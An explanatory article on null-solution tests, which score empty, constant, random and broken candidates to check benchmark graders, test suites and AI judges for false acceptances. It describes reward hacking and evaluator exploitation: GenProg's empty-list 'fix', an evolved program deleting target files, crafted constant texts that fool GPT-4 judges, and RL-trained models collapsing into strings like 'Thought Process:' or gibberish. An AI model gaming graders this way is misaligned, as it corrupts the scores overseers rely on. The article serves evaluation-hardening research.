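# Null-solution tests: scoring empty, constant, random and broken candidates to check an evaluator

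## What a null-solution test is

A null-solution test checks the evaluator that scores entries in an experiment or benchmark. The tester submits entries that deserve no credit, such as a blank answer or a program that crashes immediately, and looks at their scores. If a worthless entry earns points, a high score from that evaluator is weak evidence of good work. The test matters most where a computer searches thousands of possible answers and keeps the best-scoring ones, as in evolutionary computation, automated program repair, and the training and benchmarking of AI systems.

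One case comes from program repair. GenProg is a tool that fixes faulty programs by imitating evolution. It makes altered copies of a program, runs the user's test cases on each copy, and breeds further copies from the ones that do well, as its makers describe in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, recounts what happened when MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. Researchers there wrote tests that measured whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg left the sorting fault alone and produced a program that always returned an empty list, which got full marks because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

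The program GenProg produced, which returns an empty list, takes a minute to write by hand, and running the tests on it beforehand would have exposed the fault in seconds. Lehman and colleagues attribute such failures to people writing tests with human programmers in mind. A human asked to fix a sort would not return an empty list, so nobody thinks to check that the numbers are still there.

The slides for a 2013 keynote by Westley Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, list three questions to ask about any test: whether an empty program can pass it, whether an infinite loop can, and whether a program that always crashes can. An empty program would pass two of the examples of bad tests in the keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. One accepts anything that finishes within ten seconds, and the other accepts any output that lacks a certain forbidden string.

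### Evaluators, candidates and two kinds of error

Different fields have different names for the same parts, so some common terms help. An *evaluator* is anything that turns a piece of work into a score, such as a test suite, a benchmark's grading script, an AI model acting as judge, or a fitness function (the formula that determines which individuals reproduce in simulated evolution). A *candidate* is anything submitted for scoring, such as a program, an answer or the full record of an AI agent's run. An *optimizer* is any process that searches for high-scoring candidates. At Lincoln Labs, the ordering tests were the evaluator, each altered copy of the sorting program was a candidate, and GenProg was the optimizer.

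An evaluator can make a *false acceptance*, crediting a candidate that does not do the task, or a *false rejection*, denying credit to one that does. The Harbor team calls these a false pass and a false fail. It found many of both in 2026 while selecting 82 hard tasks for AI agents from 6,627 candidate tasks across 54 benchmarks. One coding task passed an agent that typed in the expected value, because the grader did not check whether the computation had run. Another failed correct solutions for not using particular log-message formats that the instructions never mentioned. Human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest-looking tasks as broken.

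False rejections can distort results just as badly. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. Among other faults, the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score was 95%. Null candidates cannot reveal this kind of error, so the test's last step uses a candidate that should pass.

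### Why a rare false acceptance becomes a likely result

A marking scheme that wrongly passes one bad essay in a thousand is acceptable for a teacher with thirty essays to mark, but the same error rate can ruin a search through many candidates.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the candidates an optimizer tries are worthless but get full marks. If it makes *N* independent tries, the chance that at least one worthless candidate gets full marks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 1% after ten tries, 63% after a thousand and over 99% after five thousand. Anthropic uses the same arithmetic for genuine successes under the name pass@k, the chance that at least one of an agent's *k* attempts passes, which also rises with the number of attempts.

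The difficulty of the real task also matters. Let *q* be the fraction of candidates that are genuine solutions. The first candidate to get full marks is then worthless with probability *p* / (*p* + *q*). If genuine solutions turn up once in 100,000 tries and false acceptances once in 1,000, about 99% of searches that stop at the first full-marks candidate return a worthless one. This probability does not depend on *N*, so searching longer does not help. A better evaluator would lower it, as would an optimizer that is better at the actual task.

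Real optimizers are usually worse than this, because their tries are not independent. Evolution builds on whatever scored well in the last round, so partial credit for the wrong thing steers the next round toward more of it. Lehman and colleagues also observe that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the experimenter wanted, which in the terms above means that *p* tends to exceed *q* when the task is hard. One false acceptance can also raise the scores of other candidates. In another experiment they describe, the fitness function compared each program's output with target files on disk. After several generations, many perfect scores suddenly appeared. One program had deleted the target files, and without them the comparison gave full marks to that program and all the others.

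No finite set of tests brings *p* to zero. Le Goues and colleagues point out that one can always construct a program that satisfies a partial specification but fails the full, unwritten one. So the realistic aim is to eliminate the false acceptances that a search will reach first, which probably involve the simplest candidates.

### Running the test

A *null solution* is a candidate known in advance to deserve no credit. There are four kinds. An empty one contains nothing or does nothing, like the program that returned an empty list or an agent that stops immediately. Such an agent still passes 38% of the airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). A constant one gives the same answer to every question. A random one picks its answers at random. A broken one resembles real work but contains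 a deliberate fault.

The procedure has six steps.

1. Choose the null solutions, and make sure that each really deserves nothing. This takes some thought where the right response is sometimes to do nothing. Bathla (2026), in *Navital Gym*, built a set of agent tasks on Indian payments, tax and customer support, many of which have no valid answer, so that refusing is correct. The grader therefore demands the right reason along with the refusal. Of Bathla's three scripted agents that read nothing, the one that hands in an empty answer and the one that always refuses solved none of the 50 payment tasks. The one that always gives the commonest answer solved two.

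2. Send them through the same scoring path as real candidates, from submission to final number. Weimer describes a case where this would have mattered. GenProg's wrapper and the test software of the PHP language disagreed about how to read the code a program leaves behind when it ends, and as a result a program that crashed every time counted as passing. Checking either piece of software alone would probably have missed it.

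3. Record the *score floor*, meaning the score that a null solution gets, for each task separately. An average floor of 5% might be a sliver of credit on every task or full credit on one task in twenty, and the two need different repairs.

4. Account for every point. Some are harmless, since a coin will get about half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. Others lead straight to a fault. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to collect trade-style records from an unreliable data service and hand them in with a summary and a log. An empty data file with a tidy summary and log scored 0.648 out of 1. The points came from rules that never looked at the records: the "correctness" rule, for instance, compared the number of lines submitted with the number the agent itself had declared.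 A set of invented records got 0.987, exactly what the correct records got.

5. Repair the evaluator and run the null solutions again. Zhang and colleagues compared the submitted records with the true ones instead, using F1, a standard measure that penalises both missing and false entries. The invented set then scored 0 and the correct set 1. Sometimes dropping the task is the better repair. The framework in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) runs its full checking code on the untouched starting state and excludes any configuration in which the task already counts as done.

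6. Confirm that a *reference solution*, a candidate known to be correct, still passes. Without this step an evaluator that gives everybody zero would look flawless. Anthropic recommends writing one for every task, since it also proves that the task is solvable, and Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, has a built-in "Oracle agent" whose only job is to execute it.

Step 6 matters because people who tighten a grader tend to make it too strict, and because it may already be rejecting good work. When Bathla corrected errors in the graders and tasks of Navital Gym, the score of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 264 to 315 out of 321. Presumably the old graders had been rejecting good work, though some of the fixes also changed the task prompts. A clean run through all six steps still covers only the null solutions that somebody thought to try.

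### Null solutions and degenerate baselines

A *degenerate baseline* is a method too crude to have the ability that the evaluator is supposed to measure, which researchers score beside serious methods for comparison. Unlike a null solution, it may do the task perfectly well. A null solution fails by construction, so any credit it gets beyond chance points to an error in the evaluator. If a degenerate baseline matches the serious methods, the evaluator may have marked every candidate correctly and still be useless for telling good methods from bad ones.

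ComtradeBench had both problems. Besides the empty file and the invented records, Zhang and colleagues tested a script with fixed rules and no language model. It scored 96.8 out of 100, while two leading models, Kimi and Claude, each scored 97.5. The scores were close because of the *scaffold*, the code around a model that lets it act, not because of the scorer. The scaffold retried failed requests, paged through the results, removed duplicates and submitted the output, leaving the model almost nothing to do.

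This is why repairing the scorer was not enough. Under the original scaffold, seven models produced byte-identical submissions, so the new scorer tied them just as the old one had. Differences appeared only after Zhang and colleagues also let the models make those decisions themselves. Scores among eight models then ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for two older open models. Someone who had tried only null solutions would have fixed the scorer but still published tied scores.

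Some low-effort candidates do part of the work. Bathla's scripted agent reads everything in the tax tasks but makes two deliberate mistakes, and it scores 80%. Giving it partial credit is not obviously wrong, but the score suggests that these tasks leave little room to separate a careful agent from a careless one. The two larger Claude models in Bathla's comparison both solved all 50.

### Controls and planted faults

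Null solutions are *negative controls* for an evaluator, a kind of check laboratory scientists have long used. A biologist testing samples for a virus also tests a sample known not to contain it, such as clean water. If that sample comes out positive, something has contaminated the batch and none of the other positives count. The biologist also tests a *positive control*, a sample known to contain the virus. If that comes out negative, the test isn't detecting the virus. A reference solution is a positive control for an evaluator.

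Some benchmark builders have adopted the term "control" along with the method. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which scores agents on making programs run faster, ran 14 planned controls on its checker. Every valid variant passed and all eight invalid ones failed. Four of the invalid variants had passed tests of the individual component and failed only when the checker ran the whole application, which is another reason to use the full scoring path. *Back to Basics* (2026), on agents that use websites, tests each checker on a recording of the task done correctly and on negative controls.

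Positive controls matter for audits too. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) looked for tools that do not work as documented and for signs that this changes scores. A first experiment followed the benchmarks' own reference solutions and gave a null result. That could have meant that no route through the tasks reaches a defect, or that the reference solutions happen to avoid the defects. So a second experiment used hand-built routes to the defects to test whether the audit would detect a change when there was one.

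The idea of planting faults comes from software testing. In mutation testing, programmers make small deliberate errors in a working program and check whether any of its tests fail. GenProg's developers added a related "sanity check" early on, which confirms that the faulty program fails the tests for its bug before any repair begins. Weimer credits it with catching a large fraction of their early difficulties in reproducing bugs. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies the same rule to newly written checks, keeping each one only if the unrepaired program fails it. The data company Scale AI similarly tests each new automatic check on a defective piece of work before using it.

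Benchmark builders do not yet routinely run both controls on every task. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark in which agents repair live web applications, and admitted a task only if the known fix passed and doing nothing failed. They compared it with twelve other benchmarks for incident response and similar operations work, and found no statement that the builders of any of the twelve had checked their tasks both ways.

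## Candidates that do nothing

The simplest null solution is an agent that takes no action and returns nothing. It should score zero on most tasks, but two common evaluator designs can give it more. One compares the state at the end of a run with the correct final state, and an agent that did nothing matches it if the correct final state is the same as the starting state. The other passes a candidate unless a check finds an error, and an empty submission may contain nothing for the check to flag.

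### τ-bench and its impossible requests

The best-measured case is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an AI agent works for an airline or a shop. A simulated customer makes a request, and the agent talks to the customer, looks things up in a database and changes records where the company's rules allow it. At the end, the evaluator compares the database with the correct version. On some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for particular words.

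Some tasks deliberately include requests that break the rules. A customer might ask to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. The agent should look up the ticket, see that no refund is due and say so. The database should therefore end the run unchanged. If the task also doesn't require specific words in the reply, an agent that does nothing passes.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns immediately. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. The page *Τ bench* on systems-analysis.ru lists 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, so the agent passed 19 and about seven, respectively. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35% on the airline tasks, lower than the agent that did nothing.

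Requiring success in repeated trials favors the do-nothing agent. τ-bench also reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* separate attempts at a task. If an agent solved each airline task four times out of five, independently, its pass^5 would be 0.8^5, or 33%. The do-nothing agent does the same thing every time, so its score stays at 38% for any *k*.

The finding came from a wider survey in which Zhu and colleagues collected 17 widely used agent benchmarks, most of which large AI companies had cited when releasing models between January 2024 and March 2025. They based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on the flaws they found in these benchmarks, earlier reports and their own experience. They then applied it to ten of the 17, gave one point for each item a benchmark satisfied, and ran experiments to confirm the problems it revealed.

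The checklist is organised around *task validity* and *outcome validity*. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. It has outcome validity when a passing mark means the agent solved the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in how they reported results.

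The study lists the do-nothing result under both task validity and outcome validity, and which one applies depends on what solving the task means. If the task is to leave the customer's ticket unchanged, the do-nothing agent solved it without knowing any airline rules, so task validity fails. If the task is to check the ticket and tell the customer no, the agent solved nothing and the evaluator passed it anyway, so outcome validity fails. The second reading seems better, because no airline would count an unanswered customer as served. It also suggests a fix, which is to check what the agent told the customer.

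### What a high floor does to other scores

In an invented benchmark with the same structure, 31 of the 50 tasks require a change to the database and 19 require none.

| Agent | Correct on the 31 that need a change | Correct on the 19 that need none | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 19 | 38% |
| Solves some tasks, but acts when it shouldn't | 15 | 2 | 34% |
| Solves the same tasks and leaves the rest alone | 15 | 19 | 68% |

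The agent in the middle row solved 15 tasks that the do-nothing agent could not, but it ranks lower because it made unwanted changes in 17 of the other 19. In general, an agent that solves *s* of the 31 and wrongly acts on *w* of the 19 scores (*s* + 19 − *w*) / 50, so it beats the do-nothing agent only if *s* is greater than *w*.

That ranking may be reasonable, since an airline might well prefer an idle agent to one that issues 17 refunds the airline doesn't owe. But a total of 34% doesn't show whether an agent is reckless or merely weak.

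Real scores have the same problem. The top agent on the Princeton HAL team's leaderboard for the original tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, uses OpenAI's o4-mini and solved 28 of 50 tasks (56%). If it got all 19 no-change tasks right, it solved only nine of the other 31, and if it got all 19 wrong, it solved 28 of them. Its success rate on the tasks that require a change could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 90%.

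### Whether later versions closed the gap

Several later releases fixed other problems in τ-bench, but it is unclear whether any of them stopped silent agents from passing refusal tasks. *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, has separate checks for the state of the database, the information the agent gave the customer, plain-language statements about the run, and the actions the agent had to take. A silent agent would fail a refusal task that required it to look up the ticket or tell the customer why there was no refund. The score a silent agent gets therefore depends on how many refusal tasks include such a check.

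The new evaluator also gives zero to any run that neither the agent nor the customer ended. This catches an agent that hangs, but not one that immediately hands the customer over to a human, because the handover ends the run properly. The rule had a side effect in *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), which tested controllers, small programs that choose an agent's next move, by forcing one move and cutting the run off a fixed number of turns later. Every move except the handover scored zero, whatever its merits, because the cut-off had ended the run. The controllers then never departed from a single fixed choice in 6,771 decisions. They seemed to have learned nothing, but the cut-off had caused the result. Giving zero by default is still the right choice, since it errs by withholding credit and people tend to notice when everything scores zero.

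Another repair may have raised the score that a do-nothing agent gets. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) corrected wrong answer keys and unclear instructions in the airline and retail tasks and released the result as τ-Bench Verified. In one airline task, the old key had the agent send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows a certificate only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer did not want to do. The corrected solution only looks up the customer's details. That is surely right, but it leaves the database unchanged, so a do-nothing agent that used to fail this task now passes it unless the evaluator also checks the agent's reply.

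The same study fitted a statistical model of what separates successful runs from failed ones. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action, relative to the reference solution, cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. Cuadron and colleagues conclude that agents need safeguards around actions that change something. Some of the contrast must come from the scoring, though, since lookups don't change the database that the evaluator checks. On the 19 no-change tasks, a do-nothing agent skips every lookup in the reference solution and loses no points for it.

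HAL went further and kept only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, as *τ-bench (airline, clean)* explains. Some of the discarded tasks had answer keys that included cancelling flights or issuing certificates against the policy. A do-nothing agent fails those tasks, so removing them raises its percentage on the remaining ones. Removing the other discarded tasks could raise or lower it. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist had given τ-bench credit for correct answer keys because the τ-bench paper described a manual check, which is a reason to trust results from running candidates more than a benchmark's account of its own quality control.

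Sierra, the company that maintains τ-bench, has since added a broad set of community fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. A list of corrected keys doesn't show what an idle agent would score on the new version, but running one would, and doing so takes almost no resources.

### Evaluators that pass by default

WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites. Some of its questions have no answer. The answer key for these is "N/A", and an AI model judges whether the agent's reply is equivalent. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepts an empty reply, presumably because it treats a blank as meaning "not applicable". The effect on the total score is much smaller than in τ-bench. Even combined with a weakness to replies that list every possible answer, it inflates WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

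Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. In one run from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long, realistic tasks, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had to summarise a book chapter. It read the file and stopped without writing anything. The benchmark's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring code still gave it full marks.

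Shao and colleagues measure such errors with a gap, *G*, equal to the score a run received minus the score it would have received without the fault. For this single run, *G* was 1.00, the largest possible value, because the empty submission's score fell from full marks to zero when they rescored it with the validity check enforced. They found problems in six of the 105 WildClawBench runs they examined, but they chose those 105 because they looked suspicious, so the share among ordinary runs is probably lower.

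The agent in that run stopped early, as agents sometimes do. Nobody was testing the evaluator, and the audit found no sign that the agent was trying to exploit anything. Null solutions often reach evaluators by accident, so a benchmark that rewards them will give agents points for stopping early.

A default can also be deeper in the code. MLE-bench has agents enter old data-science competitions, and a wrapper around its scoring functions catches any scoring error and returns no score. According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), later code does not treat a missing score as a failure. If a submission has the right format but impossible values, the scoring function crashes and the run is recorded as not having failed.

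Averages can hide the same mistake. If an evaluator leaves crashed runs out of the total, an agent that crashes on 30 of 50 tasks and solves 10 of the other 20 scores 50%, despite solving only 20% of the benchmark. Under this rule, a do-nothing agent earns no credit on any task, but a working agent can raise its score by doing nothing on the hard ones.

Starting every score at zero and adding credit only for evidence of work fixes all of these faults. Shao and colleagues recommend that evaluators score only valid submissions. WildClawBench already had the necessary check, but the result did not affect the score. In their checklist for benchmark builders, Wang and colleagues ask them to confirm that the evaluator calls its validation functions and that it never scores a category of task without inspecting the content.

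### Tests that must fail before the work begins

Some benchmarks admit a task only if an agent that does nothing would fail it. SWE-bench gives agents real bug reports from software projects and the code from before each bug was fixed. Each task has *fail-to-pass* tests, which fail on that code and pass after the project's own fix. An agent that changes nothing leaves those tests failing, so it cannot solve any task. Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, uses a no-op check to confirm that a task counts as unsolved when the agent does nothing. Incident-Arena's two-way admission rule is the same idea with a reference solution added.

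This rule is good and easy to apply, but it only excludes candidates that change nothing. Zhu and colleagues give an example from SWE-bench involving seaborn, a Python charting library. One of its functions, which fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values, broke when some values were missing. The test deletes whole rows, so *x* and *y* always lose the same entries. One agent's repair removes the blanks from each list separately, then raises an error if the lists have different lengths. It passes the test but still breaks when only a *y* value is missing. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that agents can pass about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the version with human-checked tasks, without fixing the bug.

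Requiring every task to have a test that fails at the start also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. A bug report sometimes describes correct behaviour, and the best response is to leave the code alone and explain why. No test can fail at the start of such a task, so the benchmark must exclude it. As a result, the benchmark never penalizes an agent for editing the code whenever someone complains.

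### When doing nothing is the right answer

In their checklist, Wang and colleagues tell builders to run an agent that gives empty responses on every task, and they class any task that scores above zero as having flawed evaluation logic. That verdict is correct for WildClawBench's chapter summary, MLE-bench's missing scores and τ-bench's refusals. For τ-bench, as explained earlier, a proper refusal contains words, so an evaluator that treats an empty response the same way fails to check part of the task.

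Doing nothing is sometimes correct. Suppose an agent watches a company's servers overnight and must wake an engineer if something breaks. On a quiet night it should do nothing, so a do-nothing agent gets full marks. The rule that a do-nothing candidate must score zero would exclude that task. But without any quiet nights in the benchmark, an agent that woke the engineer every hour would get a perfect score. The rule also assumes that zero means no achievement. If a benchmark reports how many times faster a program has become, an unchanged program should score 1.

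A score of zero also doesn't prove much by itself. Zhu and colleagues wrote an example of a good evaluation report for BIRD, a benchmark in which agents turn questions into database queries. The report cites a do-nothing agent's score of 0% as confirmation that the evaluation is rigorous, but it also lists 11.65% of the reference answers in a checked sample as wrong. An empty query fails whether the reference answer is right or wrong, so the do-nothing test can't detect these errors.

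So a score above zero is a reason to examine the task but doesn't prove it is flawed. If the null agent got credit through a default or a missing check, the evaluator needs repair. If doing nothing was correct, the builders need another way to keep an idle agent from scoring, and three are in use.

One way to distinguish a candidate that rightly takes no action from one that simply does nothing is to require a reason, as Navital Gym does. This suits conversational tasks, where a good worker would give a reason anyway. But it requires judging free text again, and a strict match on wording will reject good explanations, while an AI judge may be as lenient as WebArena's was. It also doesn't help on a quiet night, when nobody is there to hear a reason.

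Reporting the two kinds of task separately takes less work, and builders can do it for old results if they kept the score for each task. In the invented benchmark, the do-nothing agent gets 0% on tasks that need action and 100% on tasks that don't, while the agent that acts too often gets 48% and 11%. These scores make each agent's fault clear, but they don't provide a single figure for a leaderboard. Averaging the two percentages is worse than using the original total, since it gives the do-nothing agent 50% and the other agent about 30%.

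*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves that problem by pairing tasks. In each of its 263 pairs, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask a question on the other. The two tasks differ in a single detail of the instructions, the tools or the environment, and an agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. In one task where the agent should hold back, the user wants a briefing from a policy document described as the approved 2024 draft, but the file gives its version as 2024 while the official registry lists 2025.

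If an agent gets credit only for passing both a task that calls for action and a paired task that calls for refusal, always acting and always refusing both score 0%. An agent that ignores the content and acts independently on each task with probability *a* passes the action task with probability at most *a* and the refusal task with probability at most 1 − *a*. Its chance of passing both is therefore at most *a*(1 − *a*), which is never more than 25%.

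Real agents found this hard. The best of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and 13 of them got fewer than half. The newest of the 17 were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current models may do better. Some agents took the irreversible step before raising the objection. For instance, they cancelled a customer's flight, then found that no suitable replacement existed and reported that they could not rebook. Skill at holding back was also largely independent of skill at solving tasks, which suggests that a single score for both kinds of task mixes two different abilities.

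Pairing also protects against a lenient judge. AgentAbstain does not count silently stopping as a refusal, but an AI judge alone decides about half of its pairs, those where the task is to report something without changing anything. If the judge made WebArena's mistake and accepted silence, a silent agent would pass the refusal task but still fail the twin that asked for a report, so the pair would score zero.

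The main drawback of pairs is the work of building the twins. Liu and colleagues generated theirs automatically, and three human reviewers rated between 94% and 98% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed, so a few are probably faulty. For an existing benchmark, it is more practical to report the scores separately and require the agent to give a reason for doing nothing whenever it is talking to someone. A new benchmark that includes correct inaction should use pairs, which work even for the overnight watch. The quiet night's twin has the same logs with one real fault added, and an agent gets credit only if it lets the engineer sleep on the quiet night and wakes them for the fault.

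## Candidates that give every question the same answer

A *constant candidate* submits the same output for every question, such as the word "Yes", a colon, or a paragraph praising itself. A *blind candidate* tries to answer but receives only part of the input. For example, a model might have to choose among four options without seeing the question.

High scores for constant and blind candidates point to different faults. On a test with a fixed set of answers, a constant candidate scores on every question that happens to have its answer. On open questions it should score about zero, because its answer doesn't depend on the question, and a higher score means the grader accepts wrong answers. A blind candidate, which receives only part of each question, can score well even under a perfect grader if that part gives away the answer.

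### Null models against AI judges

Zheng, Pang and colleagues published the best-known test of constant candidates in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (October 2024). They entered these candidates, which they called null models, in three benchmarks where a version of GPT-4 judges chatbots' replies to open-ended requests. In AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4 and picks the better. The benchmark reports a win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for AI judges' tendency to favour long replies. Arena-Hard-Auto also uses pairs, while in MT-Bench the judge gives each reply a mark from 1 to 10.

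Zheng and colleagues imagined a cheater who can query the judge but cannot inspect its internals or read the benchmark's questions. The cheater therefore has to prepare one text in advance and hope it wins on every question.

The first attempt used dozens of persuasive texts written by ChatGPT. Some assured the judge that they were accurate, relevant and complete, and others told it to choose them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, these texts won less than 1% of the time. The second attempt used a text whose layout confused the judge about which parts of its input were the replies to compare. An automatic search then altered the opening of that text at random and kept the changes that made the judge more likely to choose it.

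| Reply to every question | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard-Auto | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive text | under 1% | not reported | not reported |
| Crafted layout | 76.8% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Crafted layout plus search | 86.5% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified real model at the time | 57.5% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

For null-solution testing, the gap between the first row and the others matters more than the third row, which people usually cite. Nobody designs a plain constant around the evaluator, so if it scores, a lazy or broken candidate probably will too. A crafted constant is written by people who studied the judge's instructions and tuned the text against it. Its score measures how well the judge withstands attack, and is much weaker evidence of how often ordinary candidates get credit by accident. The same judge gave 86.5% to one constant and under 1% to others. Even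 those others were not entirely plain, since they contained pleas for votes, but a neutral constant would presumably have done no better against a real reply from GPT-4.

Other results suggest that the crafted scores depended on a close fit between one text and one judge. Simpler versions of the layout had win rates of 16.9% and 38.8%. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the finished texts, the win rate fell from 76.8% to 13.5% for the version without search and from 86.5% to 0.4% for the version with it.

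The attack is also relevant to honest users. The crafted layout alone won 2.9% with Llama-3-8B as judge and 0.4% with Llama-3-70B, but a new search against each judge raised these rates to 95.4% and 95.1%. Training a model against a judge is also a search with many queries, even when no one intends to cheat. So a plain constant is a reasonable minimum test for a judge that scores a finished model once, but a judge that supplies the reward in training should also be tested with an attack.

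Zheng and colleagues also tried four defences, and none was satisfactory:

- Publishing only reworded versions of the judge's instructions did not help. Texts tuned on the rewordings still won 92.1% under the real instructions, with Llama-3-8B as judge.
- A filter for improbable-looking text left the crafted layout's 76.8% unchanged.
- Reminding the judge to put its first instruction first cut that to 62.5%.
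- Randomly scrambling part of the input cut it to between 0% and 28.9%, depending on the method, but even light scrambling also brought the win rate of GPT-4o's honest replies close to zero.

### Plain strings that judges accept

Some AI judges accept constant answers that nobody designed to fool them. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case found by accident during reinforcement learning, in which training makes a model's rewarded answers more likely. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rewarded answers by comparing them with a reference answer. During training, the model's answers shrank to a few words. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of its answers were just "Thought Process:", and the judge marked about 90% of all its answers correct.

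Zhao and colleagues then tested judges directly with ten short strings: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, two stock openings such as "Thought process:", and the word "Solution" in four languages. They sent each string as the answer to every question in five question sets, three of them mathematical. The standard instructions told the judge to answer "NO" if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

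| Judge | Average acceptance | Highest for one string on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

All these figures should be zero. The averages also hide large differences between question sets. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, but to none of the 6,000 in a general-knowledge set. A judge can pass a null-solution test on one kind of question and fail it on another, so testers should use the questions that the judge will mark.

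A blank response fooled strong judges while ChatGPT's persuasive texts failed on AlpacaEval, probably because AlpacaEval's judge compares each candidate with a real reply, and one that doesn't answer the question looks bad beside it. Zhao and colleagues' judges saw only a question, a reference answer and a response with nothing in it to contradict the reference. Zhao and colleagues tentatively suggest that large models sometimes solve the question themselves, find that their own answer agrees with the reference and output "YES", in effect ignoring the candidate. This fits their finding that the 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models accepted more worthless strings than the 7B and 14B models.

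These judges are now old, and some newer ones do much better. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried 14 worthless strings on 471 maths problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of them on at most 1.5% of the problems. Qwen3.6-35B, from the same family, accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%, but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Testing Qwen3.6 with only that second string, the phrase that made the problem famous, would have made it look nearly sound. Constants take little compute to run, so there is little reason to try only one or two.

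*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checks, describes ten training runs on MATH that used a yes-or-no AI judge. Five of them collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty replies. Gupta and Joshi conclude that AI judges generally lean towards accepting. In one of the studies, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. One exception, a maths reward model, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers, so it would look excellent in a null-solution test even though it rejected 39.2% of right ones.

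### Which worthless answers an optimizer finds

A judge's acceptance rate for a string does not show whether an optimizer will exploit the string. Lyu and colleagues studied this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on maths problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. Before training, they measured how often the model produced each of the 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. They multiplied the two rates to get the *exposure*, expressed as the expected number of rewarded worthless answers per training step.

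Each step used 256 answers. If 2% of the model's answers were of some worthless kind and the judge accepted 60% of those, it would accept about three of them per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). The product 0.02 × 0.6 is the fraction *p* from the arithmetic of false acceptances, and a null-solution test measures only the second factor, the judge's acceptance rate.

How often the judge accepted a kind of answer and how often the model produced it both mattered. The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first kind of answer it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs but the highest acceptance rate in only six. In five of the 12, it was neither the kind the judge accepted most nor the kind the model produced most. No kind of answer with an exposure below 1.92 took over in any of these runs.

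Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. The model exploited the judge on the hard problems in seven pairs and never on the easy problems. The training method rewards each answer relative to the model's other attempts at the same problem, so an accepted "{" stands out when nearly all honest attempts fail. It carried about 2.6 times as much weight on hard problems as on easy ones. As in the earlier arithmetic, a false acceptance does the most damage where genuine solutions are rare.

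Without intervention, the small model produced the strings in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training data, replacing about a quarter of the examples in the main runs. Runs without planting showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The results are therefore good evidence of which flaw a model exploits first, but not of how often exploitation happens in normal training.

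It sometimes happens without planting. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on maths problems. Ordinary rules checked its answers, and an AI judge reconsidered those the rules rejected. After about 450 iterations, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's independent marks fell, because the model had begun to submit single symbols and long stretches of gibberish.

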